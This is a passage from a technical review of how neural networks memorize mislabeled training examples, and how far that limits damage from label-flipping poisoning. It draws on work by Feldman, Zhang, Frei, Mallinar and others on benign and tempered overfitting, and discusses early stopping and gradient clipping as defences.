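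A developer could largely prevent memorization with differential privacy, a family of training methods that limits how much any single example can affect the model. This would also limit what a single poisoned point can do. Feldman calculates how much error increases with ten classes and a cap of 0.5 on every memorization score. With 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, the lowest achievable error is 1.8%, and the cap adds about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the lowest achievable error is 11.3%, and the cap adds 3.5 points. If one model serves a large and a small group of users, the small group can lose more than twice as much accuracy because it contributes fewer examples.

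### What a wrong label on a singleton costs

So far, each subpopulation has been a single point that the model labels correctly or incorrectly. A real photograph almost never recurs exactly, so fitting one helps only if the prediction carries over to similar photographs. Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it with a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the model's predictions on the training example and on other members of its subpopulation follow the same probabilities, while at λ = 0 they need not be related. Each singleton the model fails to fit then adds at least λτ₁ to its expected error.

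He shows that coupling is strong for the nearest-neighbor rule when subpopulations are well separated, and for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have very many features. He argues only by analogy for deep networks, because they share some properties with both methods.

Coupling creates a tension in the buffer argument. If memorizing a training point had no effect on predictions for other inputs, neither wrong labels nor correct labels on rare examples would change accuracy on new data. If networks do benefit from memorizing rare examples, a wrong label on one of them should usually affect predictions for the rest of its subpopulation too. The effect can still be local in the weaker sense that it stays within one small subpopulation.

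A flip on a singleton then costs roughly the frequency of its subpopulation. Suppose an attacker flips the labels of 1,500 singletons in the Zipf example, which is 3% of the training set. The expected loss is

1,500 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

This estimate is worked out here from Feldman's formula and does not appear in his paper. It assumes that:

- the frequencies follow the Zipf distribution above, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples;
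- every flip lands on a singleton, but the attacker can't tell which singletons come from the more common subpopulations;
- the network would have classified all of these subpopulations correctly without the attack;
- the network fits every wrong label and gives it to the whole subpopulation (λ = 1), but to no other inputs.

The estimated loss can change a lot under different assumptions. If each wrong label spread to only half of its subpopulation, the loss would be 0.7 points. If the attacker flipped 1,500 labels at random, only about 255 would belong to singletons, and those would cause a loss of about 0.24 points. If the attacker knew which inputs would be most common in use and flipped the labels of the 1,500 singletons from the most common subpopulations, the loss would rise to about 4 points.

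Most of the 1.4-point loss comes from losing correct labels. If someone had deleted the 1,500 examples instead, the network would have had to guess among ten classes on those subpopulations and would have been wrong nine times out of ten, a loss of about 1.27 points. Memorizing the wrong labels adds only 0.14 points in this model, mainly because the network has little accuracy left to lose on singletons once their correct labels are gone. This agrees with Rolnick and colleagues' finding that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones. Real networks probably guess better than chance about unfamiliar subpopulations, though, so memorization may cause a larger share of the loss in practice.

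Feldman notes that memorizing a wrong label in a crowded subpopulation is unnecessary and can even be harmful. Suppose 200 of the 50,000 training examples show ordinary cats on sofas, and the attacker flips the label of one. The other 199 are enough to infer the correct label, so a learner loses nothing by leaving the flipped one unfitted. Under the nearest-neighbor rule, the flipped example would cause errors on about 1/50,000 of all test inputs on average, roughly twice the expected error from a flipped singleton. That error would fall to zero or close to it if the learner followed the majority label or applied the wrong label only to inputs very close to the flipped example. An attacker can change the majority by relabeling most of the subpopulation, but that takes coordinated poisons.

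### Evidence from trained networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Measuring the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, because each example needs its own set of models trained without it. They instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, giving every model a random 70% of the training data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it, which let them estimate every score from the same set of models. The scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be with the full training sets, because each model had less data.

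About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Among the images that Feldman and Zhang display, those with scores near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled, as the theory predicts. Removing that 32% from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some had wrong labels, but the difference of 0.8 points is modest for about 400,000 images.

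Zheng and Jiang (2022) found similar evidence for text in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. They ranked training examples for three language tasks by an approximate memorization score. Among movie reviews labeled negative, the most memorized tenth averaged 36% positive phrases, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. One highly memorized positive review praised a film for having "no clear-cut hero and no all-out villain". On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The score estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Usynin and colleagues report that such estimates often agree poorly with real retraining in deep networks, so the removal tests are more convincing than the individual scores.

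The most important result for the buffer argument is about individual pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images (with a score of at least 0.25) that raised the probability of a correct prediction on a particular test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in those pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
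|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |

Memorized examples can affect other inputs, but the effects were narrow in Feldman and Zhang's experiment. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, test accuracy fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of those points. This is good evidence for the weaker kind of locality, in which a memorized example affects a small group of similar inputs.

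The number of pairs doesn't show how many memorized images have such effects. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images but only 50,000 test images, so a subpopulation with one training example would usually have no test image to reveal an effect. Some pairs also come from flaws in the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs were below that level.

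A more serious limitation for poisoning is that Feldman and Zhang considered only pairs from the same class in which the training image helped. Their results would not include a cat labeled "truck" that makes a network misclassify another cat. If memorizing one image can help a network classify a similar test image correctly, memorizing a wrong label could presumably cause an error, but the pairs do not show this directly.

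Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, froze its lower layers and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 training images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed odd images near others of the same class, so the last layer had little left to memorize. This suggests that networks fit odd examples mostly by changing the way they represent those examples, as the fully retrained network did in the dog-and-fish experiment.

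Becker and colleagues suppressed memorization during training by penalizing a network whenever the added layer could predict the random labels from the network's features. On CIFAR-100, this lowered test accuracy, partly because the dataset contains near-duplicates of its own test images. On the full ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but the gain disappeared when they trained on small fractions of the dataset. On a version of ImageNet with very few images of some classes, the network could no longer correctly classify images from those classes. These results fit the view that memorization helps mainly where examples are scarce.

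Becker and colleagues also ran the experiment with 10% of the ImageNet labels made wrong. The penalty lowered training accuracy on the wrongly labeled images, left it high on the others, and improved test accuracy. That suggests memorizing the wrong labels had done some harm, though it is hard to say how much, since the penalty had also helped without added noise. The penalty did not simply remove memorization. When they applied it only to the last layer of the feature extractor, the random labels became easier to read from several earlier layers, and when they applied it to every layer, test accuracy no longer improved.

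### Memorized examples in combination

The estimate of 1.4 points assumes that a wrong label affects only inputs similar to the poisoned example. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a memorized example can also help a model with new combinations of parts it has seen only separately. In their theoretical setting, each input contains a few features out of a very large number, and the correct output is a weighted sum of those features. Common features appear often enough for the model to learn their weights accurately. A single example with one rare feature is then enough to learn that feature's weight, because the model can subtract what the common features contribute and attribute the remainder to the rare one. The model can then predict the output for new combinations of rare features.

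They tested a version of this with neural networks. Each input consisted of three images, mostly MNIST digits, and the network had to predict the sum of their labels. Ten handwritten characters from another dataset, Omniglot, each appeared exactly once in the training data, with a label from 0 to 9. Every test input contained two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining them had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18. Strong weight decay, which prevented them from fitting the training data quite as closely, raised their test losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer onward had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, so memorized examples were useful in new combinations only if the architecture processed the images separately before combining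 them.

The same mechanism should spread wrong labels. In the theoretical setting, any error in the label of an example with a once-seen feature goes almost entirely into that feature's weight. If the label is too high by 3, the model will overestimate the output by about 3 on every later input that contains the feature in the same form. Zhou and colleagues prove that for test inputs with t once-seen features, the squared error due to random label noise grows roughly in proportion to t. Random errors partly cancel, but if an attacker could make all t errors push the same way on some input, the total error would be t times as large as each individual error, and its square would be t² times as large as each individual squared error.

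Two poisoned points with different rare features can therefore still affect the same test input if it contains both features. The frequency of a singleton's subpopulation then underestimates the harm from a wrong label, because the harm depends on how often the mislabeled part appears across all inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mislabeled rare examples can hurt composition, but they did not test this directly by mislabeling the Omniglot characters.

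## How a network can fit a wrong label without changing other predictions

In the setting that Zhou and colleagues studied, a wrong label on an example with a feature seen only once in training harms predictions only on inputs that share the feature. If every training example had its own feature that never recurred, a network could use those features to fit wrong labels and leave its other predictions nearly unchanged. Random inputs with enough dimensions have such features, and most proofs that a model can harmlessly interpolate its training data (fit every label exactly) depend on them. Theorists call the harmless case benign overfitting, in which a model interpolates noisy data but its excess error shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

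### Nearly orthogonal examples

Two inputs can be compared using their dot product, which is the sum of their feature-by-feature products. It is zero when the inputs, pictured as arrows, are orthogonal (at right angles).

Suppose each input has p features, all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of an input with itself is about p, because every term is a square. The dot product of two different inputs has positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only √p. With 100,000 features, an input's dot product with itself is about 100,000, while its dot product with another input is typically about 316 in size, so the two inputs are typically within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular.

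A linear classifier scores an input by taking its dot product with a weight vector w, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Adding a training input to w therefore raises that input's score by 100,000 but changes the score of any other input by only a few hundred, so the input's direction serves as its private feature.

### A worked example

Inputs in a real class also share a pattern that a network can learn. Suppose each input has 100,000 features and equals μ plus random noise in one class and −μ plus random noise in the other. Here μ is a fixed vector with squared length 100, and the noise in each feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. There are n = 100 training examples, with labels y of +1 or −1. The weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, which is also the direction of the first gradient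 step from zero weights.

With correct labels, the score of a training point, multiplied by its label, has three parts:

- The point's own term is its dot product with itself, about 100,000.
- The shared signal comes from μ, which all the examples have in common. Each example contributes about 100, which makes about 10,000 in total.
- Chance overlaps with the noise in the other examples add or subtract about 3,300.

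A new input has no term of its own, so its score is 10,000 give or take 3,300. The classifier gets it wrong only when chance overlaps push the score toward the wrong label by about three times their typical size, which happens for 0.13% of inputs.

If ten of the 100 labels are flipped, each flipped example contributes −100 to the shared signal instead of +100. The signal falls from 10,000 to 8,000, while the chance overlaps stay at about 3,300, so the error rate on fresh inputs rises to only about 0.7%. At a flipped training point, the shared signal counts about 8,000 against the wrong label, but the point's own term counts 100,000 for it, so the classifier reproduces all ten wrong labels.

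The wrong labels still raise the error rate, though. Deleting the ten examples instead would have given an error rate of about 0.2%, so most of the increase comes from the wrong labels and not from the loss of correct ones. The estimate from Feldman's formula gave the opposite result for singletons, where the network had no other examples to learn from. Here the network can learn the same thing from any of the examples, so losing a few has little effect, but each wrong label cancels a correct one.

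The example also changes what "local" means in the third step of the buffer argument. Flipping one label changes the score by 200,000 at that point and by several hundred at almost every other input, which is usually too little to change the prediction. An input of the same class also gets the wrong label if its noise is similar enough to the flipped point's noise. In this example, a correlation of about 0.08 is enough, while two independent inputs typically have a correlation of 0.003. Near-copies of a flipped point are therefore misclassified, and presumably so are inputs that share some unusual details with it, as photographs from one subpopulation do. This fits with Feldman's coupling, and it means that the example applies to little beyond isolated poisons.

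Ten flips also rotate the decision boundary by about 36 degrees. In two dimensions, a rotation that large would cause many errors, but here it raises the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. The same geometry probably explains why the rotated boundary in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment reduced test accuracy so little.

Changing the number of features while keeping μ and the 100 examples the same shows how much depends on dimension:

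| Features | Does the classifier fit the ten flipped labels? | Error on fresh inputs, no flips | Error on fresh inputs, ten flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No, the other examples outvote them | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 100,000 | Yes | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 10,000,000 | Yes | 38% | 40% |

With 1,000 features, a flipped point's own term is too small to overcome the shared signal, and the classifier is better for not fitting the wrong label. With ten million, it fits every label easily, but chance overlaps between points overwhelm the shared signal even when all the labels are correct. Harmless memorization therefore requires enough dimensions to give each point its own direction, and a shared signal strong enough to outweigh the noise those dimensions add.

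### A theorem for two-layer networks

The classifier in the example is a sum of labeled inputs, but *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, trained until they fit every label. As in the example, each input is a class mean of ±μ plus noise, although the noise need not be exactly bell-shaped. The hidden units use a smoothed leaky ReLU, a function that passes positive inputs through unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Training adjusts only the first layer, by gradient descent on the whole dataset without regularization.

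The theorem assumes a large constant C, whose value the authors do not specify, and a chosen probability of failure δ. Its main conditions are:

- the number of features p is at least C times n‖μ‖² and at least C times n² log(n/δ), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ;
- the squared length of μ is at least C log(n/δ);
- the noise rate η is at most 1/C;
- there are at least C log(1/δ) examples, and the step size and starting weights are small.

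With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the trained network then classifies every training point as labeled, wrong labels included, and

test error ≤ η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

The η appears because this test error is measured against labels that are as noisy as the training labels. For clean test error, the proof gives only the second term. The exponent in that term reflects the squared ratio of the shared signal to the chance overlaps. In the worked example, the signal is n‖μ‖² and the overlaps are about √(np), so the squared ratio is n‖μ‖⁴/p, which is 10 for the numbers above. Clean test error shrinks rapidly as this ratio grows.

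The theorem gives a weak guarantee for any particular dataset. If C were 10, the bound for the worked example would be 74%, which is worse than guessing. Even with 100 training examples and δ = 0.01, the condition on dimension requires about 92,000 × C features. The theorem is more useful as a proof that the mechanism works in principle.

This result explains only a limited amount about large networks. It holds for any number of hidden units, even one, so the spare capacity that absorbs the wrong labels comes from the number of input features, not the size of the network. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) similarly proves that on nearly orthogonal data, gradient descent drives the weights of a leaky ReLU network toward a single direction for each of its two groups of hidden units, so a wide network ends up using very little of its width.

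Memorization also happens much earlier in the proof by Frei and colleagues than in most of the experiments described above. In the proof, the network already classifies every training point as labeled after the first step of gradient descent, including the points with wrong labels. Real networks on real data must therefore be doing something that this theorem does not describe, even if the final result looks similar.

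### Why wrong labels do not take over training

The difficult part of the proof concerns a problem that does not arise in the one-step example. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, each example changes the weights in proportion to how badly the network currently fits it. Once the network fits the clean examples well, they barely change the weights. If the network still fitted the flipped examples badly, a handful of them could dominate the rest of training and undo what it had learned from the clean majority.

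Near-orthogonality prevents this, in four steps:

1. Each update improves the network's fit to an example in proportion to that example's own push, multiplied by its squared length, which is about p.
2. The other examples also affect the fit, but only through their small dot products with it. The condition on dimension keeps the sum of these effects well below p.
3. An example with a larger push therefore improves faster, which shrinks its push relative to the others. The largest push in the training set never exceeds the smallest by more than a constant factor.
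4. Clean examples move the weights toward μ and flipped ones move them away. Since no push is much larger than any other, the clean examples prevail at every step if the flipped ones are a small enough minority.

Suppose 5 of every 100 labels are wrong and no example's push is more than five times another's. If the weakest push is one unit, the 5 mislabeled examples exert at most 25 units against at least 95 from the clean ones.

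Chatterji and Long (2020) developed this argument for linear classifiers in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training points. They proved that, under nearly the same conditions, this classifier has a test error of at most η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p) for some constant c. Their exponent lacks the factor n, so it would be a hundred times smaller in the worked example. Frei and colleagues gained that factor with a tighter bound on the length of the weights. A sum of n nearly orthogonal vectors is only about √n times as long as one of them, rather than n times as long, as it would be if they all pointed the same way.

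Chatterji and Long compare the features that carry no information about the class to slack variables, which are extra quantities that let otherwise conflicting constraints all hold at once. A classifier that used only the informative features could not fit the flipped labels. The uninformative features let it fit them with little loss of accuracy on new inputs.

They also ran simulations with 100 training examples, 10% of them mislabeled, and between 100 and 3,000 features, of which 50 were informative. The classifier fitted every label in every run. For the stronger signals they tried, test error fell at first as they added uninformative features and then slowly rose again, which is consistent with the harm from extra dimensions shown in the table above. The simulations also suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, since 3,000 features is far below n² = 10,000,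 let alone n² log n.

As written, the linear proof works only if fewer than one label in 16 is wrong, and its true limit is probably lower. It covers an attacker who controls 1% of the data, but not the experiments in which networks tolerated having half their labels shuffled.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* also proves that if training continues long enough on nearly orthogonal data, a leaky ReLU network fits all its training points by the same margin, relative to the size of its weights. On such data, the network would eventually be as confident about a flipped label as about a correct one, so looking for examples that the network fits poorly may not reveal the poisoned points.

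### What the adversary may do in these proofs

Chatterji and Long describe their label noise as adversarial, as do Frei and colleagues, but their adversaries can change only labels. Each adversary assigns every possible input a probability of receiving the wrong label, and the average of these probabilities may not exceed η, a small constant that need not shrink as the training set grows. The inputs must follow the same distribution as clean data, so the adversary cannot add, move or design them, as a poisoning attacker might.

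Within that limit, the adversary can, for example, flip every label in one part of the input space and none elsewhere. Chatterji and Long single out this case because the effects of noisy examples have more potential to combine. The proofs also seem to depend only on the number of flipped examples and the geometry of the inputs, so they would probably still work if the adversary chose which labels to flip after seeing the training inputs.

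The adversary gains little here by concentrating the flips, because the data have no tight clusters to attack. If, in the worked example, it flips the labels of the ten examples of one class with the largest values of a particular feature, then fresh inputs from that class with similarly large values have their score lowered by a few dozen through this shared feature, compared with a signal of 8,000. In the earlier nearest-neighbor example, concentrated flips took over a whole region. The guarantee depends on the inputs having almost nothing in common except their class, and an attacker who chooses the features can break that condition.

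This can also fail on unpoisoned data. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, studied data in which examples share a feature besides their class, such as photographs of waterbirds that mostly have water in the background. The few waterbirds photographed on land have a background that suggests the wrong class. The maximum-margin boundary shifts toward this minority, and the classifier mislabels many of them. Behnia and colleagues extended the argument about balanced pushes to this setting and proved that a modified loss, with suitable settings for each group, makes the error vanish even in the group with the highest error, provided that the class feature is at least as strong as the background. A version of the result allows for corrupted labels. To use the modified loss, however, a developer must know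 which group each training example belongs to, which is rarely known for poisoned points.

### Fewer dimensions than n²

The condition p ≥ n² would require at least 2.5 billion features per image for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' cropped images had 2,352, far too few for the theorem to explain their results directly.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, reduced the requirement to a constant multiple of n. They trained the first layer of a leaky ReLU network with the hinge loss, which stops pushing on an example once the network fits it by a fixed margin. In their data, a fraction γ of each input's squared length comes from the class signal and the rest from noise orthogonal to it. With k flipped labels out of n, where k is a small enough fraction of n and γ is at least a constant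 divided by k, the network fits every label and its clean test error is at most

exp(−c d/k),

where d is the number of features and c is a constant that depends on the slope of the activation function for negative inputs. The error therefore depends on the number of dimensions per flipped label, and doubling the number of flips halves the exponent.

The proof requires only that each input's noise contain a substantial part that no combination of the other examples can reproduce, not that every pair of examples be nearly orthogonal. The network can use this part to fit the label. The bound on the size of the weights then shows that the network still uses the class signal, because fitting the clean examples without it would require larger weights than training produces.

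Under the weaker requirement, clean test error may not fall to zero. Karhadkar and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of the same exponential form, so if the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of examples and the fraction of flipped labels stays fixed, the error settles at a positive level. This is tempered overfitting, although the level can be tiny when few labels are wrong. They also proved that the buffer fails when the signal is too weak. If γ is below a constant divided by d, the network still fits every label, but its error on clean test inputs is at least one in eight.

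Even this version needs at least as many features as examples. Otherwise, some inputs are combinations of others, and a linear classifier cannot rely on each input having a direction that no other input shares. A deep network might create such directions in its hidden layers, but theorems about a single layer of trained weights do not show that it does.

Other researchers have widened the range of networks and data. Karhadkar and colleagues summarize this work:

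- Xu and Gu (2023) extended the theorem of Frei and colleagues to standard ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and to more general noise.
- George and colleagues (2023) studied ReLU networks with the hinge loss, and found that the margin of the clean data determines whether the network overfits harmfully, overfits harmlessly or does not fit the noise at all.
- Kou and colleagues (2023) treated convolutional networks, with inputs made of one patch that carries the signal and another that carries noise.
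- Xu and colleagues (2024) covered classes that no flat boundary can separate, but needed the number of features to grow as n⁵.

All of these results require nearly orthogonal inputs. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) moves somewhat closer to real data by letting the noise differ between classes, as it reports happens in real datasets. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks still concerns data with far more dimensions than examples, and argues that a fixed number of dimensions is often more realistic.

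### Narrow spikes in low dimensions

When there are few dimensions and many examples, the inputs are crowded together, and no example has a direction that the others don't share. A model can then fit a wrong label without harming its other predictions only by limiting the change to a small region around that example, as in the "spiked-smooth" curves that Wyner and colleagues described.

Belkin and colleagues gave a simple rule that predicts by a weighted vote of the k nearest training points. Each point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. At a training point, that point's own label decides the prediction, so the rule fits every training label, including wrong ones. A short distance away, the point's weight is large but finite, so the other neighbors can outvote a wrong label.

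The region where a wrong label decides the prediction can be extremely small. Suppose inputs have two features and each prediction is a vote among the 20 nearest training examples, each weighted by one divided by the square root of its distance. If one of the 20 is mislabeled and the others are spread evenly around the input, the wrong label decides the prediction only if the mislabeled example is less than about 1/640 as far from the input as the 21st neighbor is. That region is roughly two millionths of the area the neighbors occupy, compared with about a twentieth under the plain nearest-neighbor rule.

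Belkin and colleagues proved that if k grows at a suitable rate with the training set, the error of this rule approaches the lowest achievable error in any number of dimensions, and does so at the best possible rate when the task is to predict a number. Benign overfitting therefore doesn't require high dimension, though high dimension helps some rules. Linear interpolation between the corners of simplices, the other rule they studied, never reaches the lowest achievable error, but under suitable conditions the gap shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

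Spikes are harmless on average, but they leave the rule open to the small deliberate changes mentioned earlier. Belkin and colleagues proved that if labels can be wrong anywhere in the input space, the fraction of inputs that fall in spikes goes to zero as the training set grows, while every possible input ends up arbitrarily close to a spike.

Both of their rules follow a fixed recipe and involve no training. Madhow and Wang also build the spikes by hand in the proof described earlier. These constructions don't show whether gradient descent produces such spikes in a neural network, and early results in fixed dimension were mostly discouraging. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, list several standard interpolation methods whose excess error does not vanish when the data are noisy.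 One of them approximates very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

Park and colleagues then proved that a trained network can succeed with the right initialization. Their network has one hidden layer of standard ReLU units and learns to predict a number from inputs spread evenly over a sphere. A small fraction of the hidden units start with ordinary random weights. Each of the others responds at first only to inputs in a cap on the sphere so small that it almost certainly contains at most one training point.

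During training, the ordinary units learn a smooth estimate of the true pattern without fitting the noise, much as a regularized model would. The local units fit whatever error remains at each training point. Because the caps are tiny, these units have almost no effect on a new input. As the training set grows, both the training error and the excess error on new inputs go to zero, and they stay there however long training continues.

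Of these proofs, this one comes closest to the third step of the buffer argument, because a network trained by gradient descent learns the pattern with one part and stores the exceptions in another. But the result depends heavily on the starting state. The caps have to shrink as the training set grows, and nearly all the hidden units have to be local. The proof also requires a network far too wide to be practical. For three input features, the required width grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of training examples, although a much smaller network might be enough in practice. In Park and colleagues' numerical illustration, which used an idealized, infinitely wide network, average excess error fell from 14% of the noise variance with 250 examples to about 0.6% with 4,000.

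Madhow and Wang do not establish whether local units can develop during training from an ordinary starting state. If they can't, ordinary networks with few input dimensions would have to fit wrong labels with broader exceptions that also change predictions on some test inputs. That would be consistent with the experiments they cite, in which interpolating networks typically show tempered overfitting.

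## How much error remains, and whether leaving points unfitted is better

The proofs that a network can memorize wrong labels harmlessly assume unusual data or an unusual starting state, so we need experiments to find out how much error remains in ordinary networks. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sorted learning methods by the clean test error they approach as the training set grows without limit at a fixed noise rate.

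| Kind of overfitting | Clean test error in the limit | A method that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest achievable error | the weighted vote that Belkin and colleagues analyzed, in which a training point outweighs all others very close to it |
| Tempered | above the lowest achievable error, but better than guessing | the plain nearest-neighbor rule |
| Catastrophic | no better than guessing (when predicting a number, the error grows without bound) | a polynomial that passes through every training point |

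These definitions describe the error as the training set grows without limit, so the three kinds can't be told apart by a single accuracy figure. A tempered method's remaining error may be too small to matter, while a benign method may still make many mistakes with 50,000 examples. In the earlier nearest-neighbor example, more data would not reduce the error from randomly flipped labels, whether the rule uses one neighbor or three. That error goes to zero only if the number of neighbors used grows with the training set, and then the rule no longer fits the wrong labels.

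Mallinar and colleagues classify a method by its noise profile, a curve of clean test error against the noise rate. They plot the curve for increasingly large training sets to see where it settles. For a benign method, it falls to the lowest achievable error even when a fair share of the labels are wrong, while for a tempered method, the error it settles at rises with the noise rate.

The main experiment used a Wide ResNet, an image network with unusually wide layers, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) with labels flipped at various rates. Training continued until the network fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Test error rose with the noise rate, and it levelled off above zero as training images were added. The result was the same on the ten-class version and on a much easier task, in which a small network learned from points on a sphere in ten dimensions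 that all had the same true label. Even with slight label noise there, the small network misclassified some new points after fitting every training label.

The classification profiles seemed to approach straight lines with a slope of one, so 10% wrong labels would eventually produce about 10% error. The plain nearest-neighbor rule with two classes gives the same figure. This partly answers whether trained networks behave like that rule or like the rules that confine a wrong label to a tiny region, since their average error on these datasets looks like the plain rule's. If the line also holds at low noise rates, an attacker who flips 1% of the labels at random would raise the network's error by about one percentage point. Nobody had explained the slope when Mallinar and colleagues wrote, and they tested only small and moderate-sized datasets.

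### Fixed dimension and growing data

These experiments don't contradict the proofs of benign overfitting, because most of those proofs apply only when there are at least as many input features as training examples. Mallinar and colleagues keep the number of features fixed as the data grow, which is closer to practice, since collecting more photographs does not add pixels to each one. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as input features.

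High dimension can still reduce the damage. Mallinar and colleagues calculated by how much for kernel regression, which predicts a number from the similarity between a new input and each training input. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression under some training conditions. The method learns broad patterns readily and fine ones less readily, and a list of positive weights, the eigenvalues, describes how fast this readiness falls off. If the i-th weight is proportional to i^(−α) for some α above 1, then interpolating noisy data leaves, in the limit,

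excess error = (α − 1) × noise variance.

For the kernels of standard ReLU networks, α is (d + 1)/d when the inputs fill d dimensions, so the excess is the noise variance divided by d. The excess disappears if the developer adds a fixed amount of regularization, because the method then stops fitting the noise. With a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall faster than any power of i, interpolation is catastrophic. The derivation uses non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, but simulations matched it closely.

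This formula doesn't explain the classification results, because it predicts a shallow slope in high dimensions and the image networks had a slope near one. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that classification is more sensitive to noise than regression.

For classification there is a negative result in a setting much like the worked example. In Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, each input is again a class mean of ±μ plus random noise, but the number of features is only a fixed multiple r of the number of examples. The attacker, or chance, flips a fraction ρ of the labels. If the class signal is strong enough, the maximum-margin classifier's error goes to zero with correct labels, but with noisy ones it stays at or above the smaller of 2.3% and

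(ρ/(c·r)) × exp(−c·r/ρ),

where c is a constant. The ratio r/ρ is the number of features per flipped label, which is also the quantity that governs the error in Karhadkar and colleagues' bounds. This floor never falls to zero, but it can be negligible if there are many features for each wrong label. Wen and colleagues also proved that if training stops at the right moment during the first pass through the data, the error does go to zero.

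### Stopping before the network fits the noise

Memorizing a wrong label locally does less damage than bending the whole decision boundary toward it, but the network could also leave the label unfitted. The simplest way to do that is early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every point. This works because networks usually learn the shared pattern before they memorize exceptions.

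Mallinar and colleagues tested early stopping on photographs of house numbers showing a 0 or a 1. When they stopped Wide ResNets at the best point in training, the noise profile fell toward zero as the training set grew, even with a sizable share of wrong labels. When they trained the same kind of network to interpolation, the profile settled on the usual sloping line. A small network on MNIST showed the first pattern after one epoch and the second after full training.

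In a simpler experiment, the correct answer was always 1, and each training label was 1 plus random noise. Test error fell almost to its minimum early in training. It started to rise at about the point when training error dropped below the variance of the noise, which a network can achieve only by fitting the noise.

Wen and colleagues flipped between 10% and 60% of CIFAR-10's training labels and trained an 18-layer network for 200 epochs. At every noise rate, validation accuracy (measured on held-out images) rose and then fell, and the fall was sharper when more labels were wrong. They then fixed the noise rate at 20% and made a 16-layer network up to four times wider. The wider networks ended training with higher accuracy, and the first increases in width helped most. But accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed with width.

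Extra capacity made fitted wrong labels less harmful, as the buffer argument predicts. But a narrow network stopped at its best epoch did about as well as the widest network did at its best. This is evidence against relying on the argument, because the added width mostly repaired damage that stopping earlier would have avoided.

Early stopping is also hard to time. In some of these runs, accuracy fell and then partly recovered as the network approached interpolation, so stopping at the wrong epoch may be worse than not stopping early at all. The developer also needs held-out labels to find the best epoch. Random flips among those labels should do little harm, since they lower the measured accuracy in much the same way at every epoch, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip could mislead the developer about when to stop.

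When few labels are wrong, leaving points unfitted may not help. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, Wen and colleagues found no decline in performance as the network fitted the whole training set. On ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer network for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and its validation loss rose well before the end. They suspect the cause is ImageNet's mislabeled images and images that show several objects. This is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy, because validation loss can also rise when a network becomes overconfident in mistakes it already makes.

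### Limiting each example's gradient

A developer can also use gradient clipping to limit how much any one example's gradient moves the parameters. Whenever an example's gradient is longer than a chosen cap, the training algorithm shrinks it to the cap. This keeps any one example from having far more influence than the others. Near-orthogonal inputs have the same effect in Frei and colleagues' proof.

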